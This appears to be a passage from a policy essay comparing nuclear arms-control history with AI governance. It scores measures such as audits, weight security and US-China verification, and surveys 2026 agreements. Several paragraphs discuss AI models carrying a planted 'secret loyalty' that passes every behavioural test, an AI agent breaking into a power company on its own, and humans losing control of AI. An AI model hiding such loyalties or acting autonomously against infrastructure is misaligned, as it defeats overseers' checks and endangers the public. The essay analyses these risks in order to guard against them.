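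Much of the argument was over the Security Council veto, which Moscow had made a condition of joining the United Nations and was bound to defend. But the veto was probably the least important issue, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement was war, which other countries could threaten without a vote.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin seems to have seen almost no chance that the United States would hold back, and in Katzke and Futerman's game that belief makes racing the better choice. American leaders were half-hearted too. Many wanted the bomb to offset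 the large Soviet army in Europe, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

The failure did lasting harm, because the bomb was easiest to control at the start. The United States had about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948, too few, in Goldschmidt's view, to hide a significant number. A country with tens of thousands could hide hundreds. In June 1947 Gromyko offered regular international inspection of mines and plants that would remain under national ownership, a system close to the one the world adopted two decades later. Western delegates rejected the offer because they were by then convinced that only international ownership would work. Goldschmidt thinks a treaty like that might have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. But the offer may not have been sincere. A Soviet scientific adviser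 had warned the previous autumn that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification.

### Monopoly and secrecy

While the diplomats talked, Congress chose secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off cooperation even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The law was meant to keep the bomb in American hands, but it pushed Britain into building its own. The British government secretly decided to do so in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952.

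Officials disagreed about how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led wartime research, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Many others expected it to take much longer, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and the United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's best deposits. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and a car. According to the CIA's own history, the agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested one.

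American nuclear secrets leaked from the start. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed information from the American project to Moscow, and Stalin decided to copy the American method. But Soviet secrecy misled Washington, so neither side knew enough about the other, and the Americans felt safer than they were.

The monopoly also gave the United States less power than its leaders expected. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line with Moscow at first, then accepted international control after finding that the bomb did not help in negotiations. This is mild evidence against the fear that a few years of exclusive access to a decisive technology lets one country dominate the rest. The evidence is only mild because the early arsenal was tiny and American leaders were unwilling to start a preventive war. A lead in AI might also be useful in many more ways than a few bombs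 were.

The race sped up after the American monopoly ended. The number of American and Soviet warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and tested it in November 1952. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* dates the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon to August 1953, nine months later. That bomb got only part of its power from fusion, and the Soviet Union tested a full two-stage design in November 1955.

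### Civil technology in return for restraint

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. If other countries were going to learn the science anyway, Washington preferred to supply it on conditions. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 both to promote civil uses and to inspect them. American utilities began building power reactors under the Price-Anderson Act, which capped their liability for accidents. The United States also supplied research reactors to more than twenty countries. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa each received one and later built bombs. Their bomb material came from other plants, but the programme had helped train their scientists.

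India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied from abroad. Canada provided the research reactor, called CIRUS, in the 1950s, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked it. India separated plutonium from the used fuel in its own plant, with a method the United States had made public, and in May 1974 exploded a device in what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada ended nuclear cooperation but could not take the reactor back, and CIRUS ran until 2010. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on export rules much as CoCom did.

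The main bargain was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, but they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted IAEA inspections and gained a right to civil nuclear technology. About 190 countries have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

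According to Y-12, an American weapons plant, the IAEA relies on the methods the 1946 consultants rejected. The consultants' doubts were partly right. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A large plant can separate 8,000 kg a year, so a 1% measurement error would hide 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors also use seals and cameras because weighing alone cannot show whether plutonium is missing. They used to check mainly the sites that governments declared, which let Iraq, an NPT member, hide an enrichment programme until its defeat in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted wider inspection powers, but each country decides whether to accept them.

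Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy feared there would be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

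The treaty was only part of the reason that fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had warned. He was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the worst case. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan reduced their need for a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But the treaty's inspections gave each country a reason to believe that its neighbours were not building a bomb, which military alliances alone could not do.

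The treaty did far less to limit the superpowers' arsenals. The world had about 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The total has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mainly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. The IAEA's compulsory inspections don't cover the five recognised nuclear powers, so the treaty's record is little evidence of whether two great powers would accept inspections of each other.

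Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that strict agreements tend to attract few members, while agreements with many members tend to place few demands on the strongest. Nuclear history fits this pattern. Baruch's plan would have bound every country tightly, and it was never adopted. The NPT won nearly universal membership by letting the countries with the most weapons keep them. Cihon and colleagues add that the public failure of a flagship institution can discredit later, better proposals. After the 1948 deadlock, governments took nine years to create the IAEA.

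### Scores after the fact

Each score compares what happened with the same period without the policy. International ownership has two rows because nobody ever put it into practice.

| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership, as attempted | 0 (high confidence) | 0 (high) | 0 (medium) |
| International ownership, if both powers had accepted it | −1 to +1 (low) | +1 (low) | +1 (low) |
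| National monopoly with secrecy | −1 (medium) | 0 (low) | −1 (medium) |
| Civil technology in return for restraint | −1 (medium) | +1 (medium) | 0 (medium) |

A working international authority would have ended the American monopoly but created a very powerful body that few voters could influence. It scores only +1 on racing because Baruch estimated that a country seizing one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so a crisis could have restarted the race quickly.

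Secrecy scores 0 on misuse because it kept designs from some countries but gave Britain a reason to make its own. It worsened racing by adding to distrust, although the Soviet programme began before the 1946 law and would have gone ahead without it.

The two halves of the last design had opposite effects on misuse. Atoms for Peace alone would score −1 because it spread material and skills before inspectors were ready, but the treaty and its inspections more than made up for that. The treaty worsens concentration of power because it gives five countries a legal right to nuclear weapons that the rest have renounced, and those five have not disarmed, which was their side of the bargain.

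### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe defend the comparison between nuclear technology and AI as a guide to politics. In both cases, people recognised early that a fast-moving science might be catastrophic, rival states competed over it, and nobody knew how far it would go. The nuclear case also shows that a radical plan can become official policy within a year. They warn that because this is a single case, the way officials reasoned and misjudged one another is better evidence than the outcome. They also list many differences. For example, extra nuclear weapons gain a country little once it can survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful, so nuclear deterrence is harder to copy.

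In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reject the nuclear model of control and call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. A country can let inspectors into a nuclear power station without revealing much about its army. But an AI model that manages supply chains may also help coordinate drones, so checking what it does could expose both military plans and trade secrets. They cite Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's 2025 article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

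Private ownership adds to the difficulty. In 1946 the US government owned nearly every important nuclear plant and could offer to hand them over. Today companies own the leading AI models, and their shareholders, customers and foreign investors would all have a claim if Washington traded the models away.

Nuclear accounting is even less suited to model weights. Inspectors may detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The thief then needs only enough chips to run the weights, whereas stolen plutonium still has to be made into a bomb. The theft of weights may therefore give none of the warning that the 1946 plan was supposed to provide.

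Computer chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, since they are scarce and countable. But the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg in 1945. A fixed limit on chips would therefore soon be too loose. Chips run hospitals and banks as well as weapons, so an authority that owned them all would control much of the economy.

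The history of uranium also shows the risk of relying on a shortage to slow a rival. American officials thought a lack of good ore would hold the Soviet Union back, and they were wrong by years. The evidence on China's chips is better than the evidence on Soviet ore was, but a government that plans around a rival's shortage needs to know how fast the rival is overcoming it, which the CIA misjudged in 1949.

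Vaynman and Volpe propose controlling military uses of AI rather than AI itself. A "cartel" of leading countries and companies would require military systems to carry technical markers or run on separate hardware, so that outsiders could tell them from civilian ones. They cite rockets as a precedent. Early American and Soviet missiles looked much like space launchers, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos and the launchers stood on open pads, so the two were easy to tell apart.

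But governments moved their missiles underground to protect them, and armies have no similar reason to label their AI. A cartel would also give its members power over everyone outside it, as the NPT did for the five nuclear states. It would not stop a criminal from misusing an ordinary civilian model.

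## Which measures help against all three dangers?

Some measures may reduce one danger without adding to another. They make companies and governments easier to check, keep model weights from thieves, strengthen likely targets of attack, or let rivals confirm that both are holding back. None clearly reduces all three dangers on its own, and most reduce one or two and barely affect the rest. A verified US-China limit on AI comes closest to helping with all three, but it could give great power to whoever enforces it.

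### Disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish safety plans and report some incidents. To prevent coups, Forethought wants developers to disclose much more: what their models can do, who uses them, for what, and with how much compute. The duty would cover models that a company uses only internally, because those models will help build the next generation and a secret loyalty could start in them. If details were too sensitive to publish, developers would share them with expert bodies, legislators from every major party and many of their own employees, so that a president's appointees would not be the only outsiders who knew.

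Incident reports reduce catastrophic misuse when one company's warning lets others fix the same vulnerability. Criminals also learn the method from a report that comes out too early, so developers need time to fix the problem before they publish.

Publishing the abilities of unreleased American models could worsen great-power racing if it showed Beijing that China had nearly caught up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, competitors gain most from cutting corners when they are nearly level. Developers can limit this risk by publishing their safeguards and accidents while giving test results to officials and legislators in confidence, though some of those results will probably leak.

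Disclosure also relies on the company's honesty, so Forethought wants independent auditors. A model with a secret loyalty could pass every behavioural test. Auditors would therefore examine its internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and its full change history. If a company refused to give outsiders that much access, its own staff would do the checks that need the most access and outsiders would do the rest.

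Giving an auditor a copy of the weights creates one more place to steal them from. Auditors whom developers choose and pay also have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities whose issuers paid for the ratings. A regulator could assign the auditors and collect the fees, but officials would then have some influence over the results.

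Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its auditors. If 20 employees know that an executive is planting a secret loyalty in an AI system, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If AI systems do most of the work and only two people know, the chance is 19%. Legal protection for employees therefore achieves less as companies automate their own research.

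Forethought suggests making AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. But someone would have to choose those outsiders, and a government could use systems that report their users for surveillance. A spy could also pose as a whistleblower, so reports about secret work should go to inspectors or legislators with security clearance.

### Security for model weights

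Better security keeps dangerous models from criminals and foreign spies, but it also protects a monopoly. If nobody can steal a company's model weights, the company keeps its exclusive lead for longer, and strict security favours a few guarded sites that few people may enter. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the research group AI Futures Project, expects data centres that could withstand foreign intelligence services to reduce theft massively. Yet the post lists such data centres among policies whose overall effect is uncertain.

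Forethought wants security that even a chief executive cannot override, because senior insiders are best placed to plant a secret loyalty or use a model without its safeguards. Several people would have to approve any use of a model without safeguards. A different team would handle each stage of development, and at least two people would review every piece of code. Developers would also compute a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store it in several safe places.

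Comparing fingerprints later would reveal tampering, but not a loyalty that someone had trained into the model beforehand. Researchers also routinely alter copies of models, so strict controls would slow their work.

Securing model weights could ease a race by lengthening the American lead. It could also worsen the race, as Katzke and Futerman warn, by giving a rival that can no longer steal the weights more reason to attack.

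### Spending on defence

Defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including a stolen one or a Chinese open-weight model outside American jurisdiction. Governments could pay to repair the software that hospitals and water companies rely on, screen DNA orders, watch for new diseases and stockpile protective equipment.

Protection against hacking also helps a little against concentration of power, because someone planning a coup may try to seize the army's machines by hacking them. Forethought proposes using new AI hacking abilities to secure governments and AI companies before those abilities are released more widely. Several people would watch for defenders who exploit flaws instead of repairing them.

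Spending money only on finding software flaws can backfire. If AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and programmers repair 400, then 3,600 remain after six months, and attackers would have a reason to steal the list. Repairs therefore need at least as much money as searches.

Biological defence can look like preparation for attack, since testing a vaccine against an altered virus may mean making the virus. Rival governments may not believe the stated purpose, and the people doing the work gain dangerous skills. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them, although a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the question.

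### Limits on a government's own AI

Forethought would bar any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. If a coup took a third of the army's robots and ten commanders controlled a tenth each, a plotter would need four of them. The fraction needed may be much smaller, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Forethought would also have armies buy from several independent developers, so that if one company's systems were secretly loyal, they would face others that were not.

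In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes further limits. Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons at home, and could no longer get around privacy law by buying people's data from private firms. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps through an "off switch" held by a judge or legal panel.

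A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might ignore such laws. Forethought replies that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone, such as contract limits that an AI company has built into the system. But the company can then also refuse an elected government's lawful orders, which gives its executives more power. Giving a court control over the limits avoids that, though a hostile state would try to hack the controls.

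These limits do almost nothing to stop criminals. They have little effect on racing as long as they govern only who commands military AI and what it does at home, because an army can accept them without building weaker systems. Commanders may still resist any approval step that slows them down in a war.

### Limits that rivals can check

Marsh thinks an agreement on training could collapse if either side suspects the other of hiding chips or of training forbidden models on the chips it has declared. Marsh proposes guarding against hidden chips with a registry of the location and owner of every powerful AI chip. The United States could start one alone with its intelligence agencies and later compare it with a Chinese registry.

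A small error in counting chips could hide a large training run. Suppose the two registries cover ten million chips as fast as an H100, with an error of 2%. Up to 200,000 chips could be missing, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks at the speed assumed earlier. A cheater would need to link them closely to train efficiently, and together they would draw about 170 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of power to chips. A satellite can see the cooling equipment on a site that size. Splitting the chips among smaller sites would make them harder to find but slow the training.

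For declared chips, Marsh proposes equipment that would let a data centre run models from an approved list but not train new ones. Companies could keep selling access, so they would have less reason to fight the agreement than if inspectors unplugged their machines. When Marsh wrote in 2025, the equipment still had to be designed, and installing and checking it would take a few thousand vetted staff.

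Random visits could cover the remaining sites. If inspectors visit 20 of 200 declared sites each quarter, and a visit always exposes cheating, a country that cheats at one site for a year has a 34% chance of getting caught. If it cheats at five sites, the chance is 88%.

Katzke and Futerman's game gives a rough idea of how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side. Suppose a state thinks racing alone is worth 20, not the 2 they assumed, because it expects a decisive advantage. Inspectors catch it with probability *d*, in which case its rival races too and each side gets 1. Cheating is then worth 20(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, which falls below 10 once *d* passes about 53%. In the example, that state would still gain on average by cheating at a single site, but not at five.

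Inspection also creates risks. Whoever decides which models are approved gains licensing power over much of the world's AI. Inspectors may learn military or trade secrets, and a registry of data centres could be used as a list of targets. The Soviet Union had the same fear about the uranium survey proposed in the Baruch Plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting work towards AI far beyond human ability, concedes that its plan would give up the American lead and useful AI, and would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course.

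Marsh thinks waiting makes verification harder, because China is building its own chip industry and the number of chips keeps growing. The post suggests that countries start by being open about AI progress and checking each other's largest data centres, without imposing limits. At that stage, checks that reveal only where chips are and how they are used would be safer than exchanging capability results.

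### Scores

The disclosure row assumes that developers report on internal models and on attempts to plant secret loyalties, but share capability results only in confidence. The last row assumes that both the United States and China accept inspections.

| Measure | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | +1 (medium confidence) | +1 (low) | 0 (low) |
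| Independent audits | +1 (low) | +1 (medium) | 0 (medium) |
| Whistleblower protection | +1 (medium) | 0 (low) | 0 (medium) |
| Weight security against outsiders only | −1 (low) | +1 (medium) | −1 to +1 (low) |
| Weight security that also binds executives | 0 (low) | +1 (medium) | −1 to +1 (low) |
| Spending on cyber and biological defence | 0 (low) | +1 (medium) | 0 (low) |
| Legal limits on governments' own AI | +1 (medium) | 0 (medium) | 0 (low) |
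| Verified limits between states | −1 to +1 (low) | +1 (low) | +2 (low) |

Verified limits help against misuse because slower progress in frontier AI gives defenders more time. The limits' racing score would fall to +1 if trials showed that an operator could secretly train models on equipment meant only to run them. The misuse score for defence spending would rise to +2 if, by the end of 2028, most organisations fixed serious security flaws before attackers first used them and DNA suppliers everywhere screened their orders.

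### Five rival strategies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are most concerned about conflict between great powers, with terrorism close behind. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance, through anything from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. They think this threat already exists and can keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation has. To keep this deterrence stable, they propose that states explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. All states would also keep chips and model weights from terrorists, and each would strengthen its own chip industry and armed forces.

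Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects means accepting a permanent threat of attack between nuclear powers. Marsh thinks sabotage gains much less time than a deal and could plausibly start a world war. Deterrence also requires each side to judge correctly when a rival's project has become dangerous, but the CIA's forecast of the Soviet bomb was wrong by almost four years.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, worry most about an unprepared government. They don't rank the three dangers, but they expect harms to public safety and national security to force it to act. Because nobody knows what very powerful AI will do, they would avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost without limit on expert staff, information and flexible legal powers. They would fund a measure even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They published in April, two months before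 the order against Anthropic, which was close to the improvised regulation they feared.

The main drawback of preparation is its cost to taxpayers, though rules may also arrive late. Preparation can also concentrate power, since a future president could misuse an agency with deep knowledge of AI companies and flexible authority over them. Winter and Bullock's approach is safer if Congress limits those powers when it creates them.

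Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object most to restriction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents, and argues that drastic controls could make matters worse. According to Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, resilience includes protecting democratic institutions and building the technical skills that defence needs. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls non-proliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint.

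Resilience suits people whose greatest fear is concentration of power. Under this strategy some attackers will get capable models, and its success depends on governments doing ordinary work well. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because it is easier to justify acting against a few AI companies than improving defences across society. They expect harsher and less effective restrictions later if governments don't pay.

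The AI Futures Project prioritizes great-power racing, mainly because it fears that a race will end with humans losing control of AI. In its recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, actions by the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is also meant to prevent a monopoly. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes open research and many companies and countries catching up to near the frontier, with checks on computing power so that none can suddenly break away.

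The group accepts that its plan would give up the American lead and delay by a decade any cures or inventions that superintelligence might have produced. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan also depends on dangerous progress needing large, visible data centres. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a comment on the plan, discusses another problem, which is that a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee it will keep its promises later, so its rival may not trust them.

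Amodei begins with public safety, especially misuse. He proposes that outside testers check the largest models for four risks: help with hacking, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and research that could speed up the other risks. Officials could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Abroad, democracies would share chips and defences with one another, deny chips to adversaries, and invite other countries to join if they met the group's standards.

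The drawback here is added pressure toward great-power racing. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen against modern marines, and a Chinese official who believed that would have strong reason to hurry. Anthropic would have to pass the tests too, but it would also gain from a chip shortage among its Chinese competitors, so its support is weak evidence that the tradeoff is worthwhile.

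All five strategies want governments to know more about AI. Much of the remaining disagreement is over how soon AI will have transformative effects. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, expects them to take decades, which would leave time to build defences. If superintelligence could arrive around 2030, as the AI Futures Project believes, those defences may come too late, and a deal with China becomes more urgent.

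### Combinations that might repair a trade-off

An approval law concentrates power less if it guarantees access. Forethought would give different groups access to different abilities. People who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first, and several government bodies would oversee military abilities. Employees and auditors would both have access to abilities useful for AI research, and strategic planning would be widely available, including to every political party. Amodei would also require that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case.

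Sharing an ability with vetted people adds a little misuse risk. If 1,000 of them each had a one in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be about 1%. Withholding an ability from everyone works only if nobody can get around the safeguards. Otherwise, whoever gets around them is the only person who has the ability.

Delaying the open release of a model is worthwhile only if there is money to repair the software flaws it would expose. Suppose a new model would expose 3,000 serious flaws. If programmers can repair 200 a month, 1,800 will remain when the weights come out after a six-month delay. If public funding raises the rate to 500 a month, all of them will be repaired by then. A longer delay without the funding may not work, because Chinese developers could publish a comparable model in the meantime. Models that could help make a biological weapon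 would still stay closed.

Verified limits on model capability need to be combined with measures on access and defence. If the strongest models stop improving, other developers catch up and no company keeps a long exclusive lead. But open-weight models also reach the limit within months, so if the limit is set above the level at which models help with mass attacks, many people would be able to get that help.

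| Combination | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-reviewed approval, guaranteed access and limits on government use | +1 (low confidence) | +1 (medium) | 0 (low) |
| Tested open release after six months, with funded repairs | +1 (low) | +1 (low) | 0 (low) |
| Verified limits, several independent developers and funded defences | 0 to +1 (low) | +1 (low) | +2 (low) |

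Congress could pass the first two combinations on its own, but the third needs Beijing's consent. The third's score on concentration of power would fall to −1 if one government controlled the inspectors.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

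If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company on its own, a quick warning through the alert channel might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered an attack. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

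Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear because Bessent applied the pledge first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or approved a machine's advice in two seconds.

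At the same meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington tightened its chip controls that week. Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, but analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the tighter controls to test the truce.

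A wider group signed the Paris Call on 9 November. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and reports that others may still join. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

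The Paris Call lists many of the measures that score well against concentration of power and catastrophic misuse, but it has no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The position Trump took in Shenzhen makes American support unlikely.

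Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the officials who will answer the alert channel and schedule a test message, which would let each government check that the other had kept a promise about AI.
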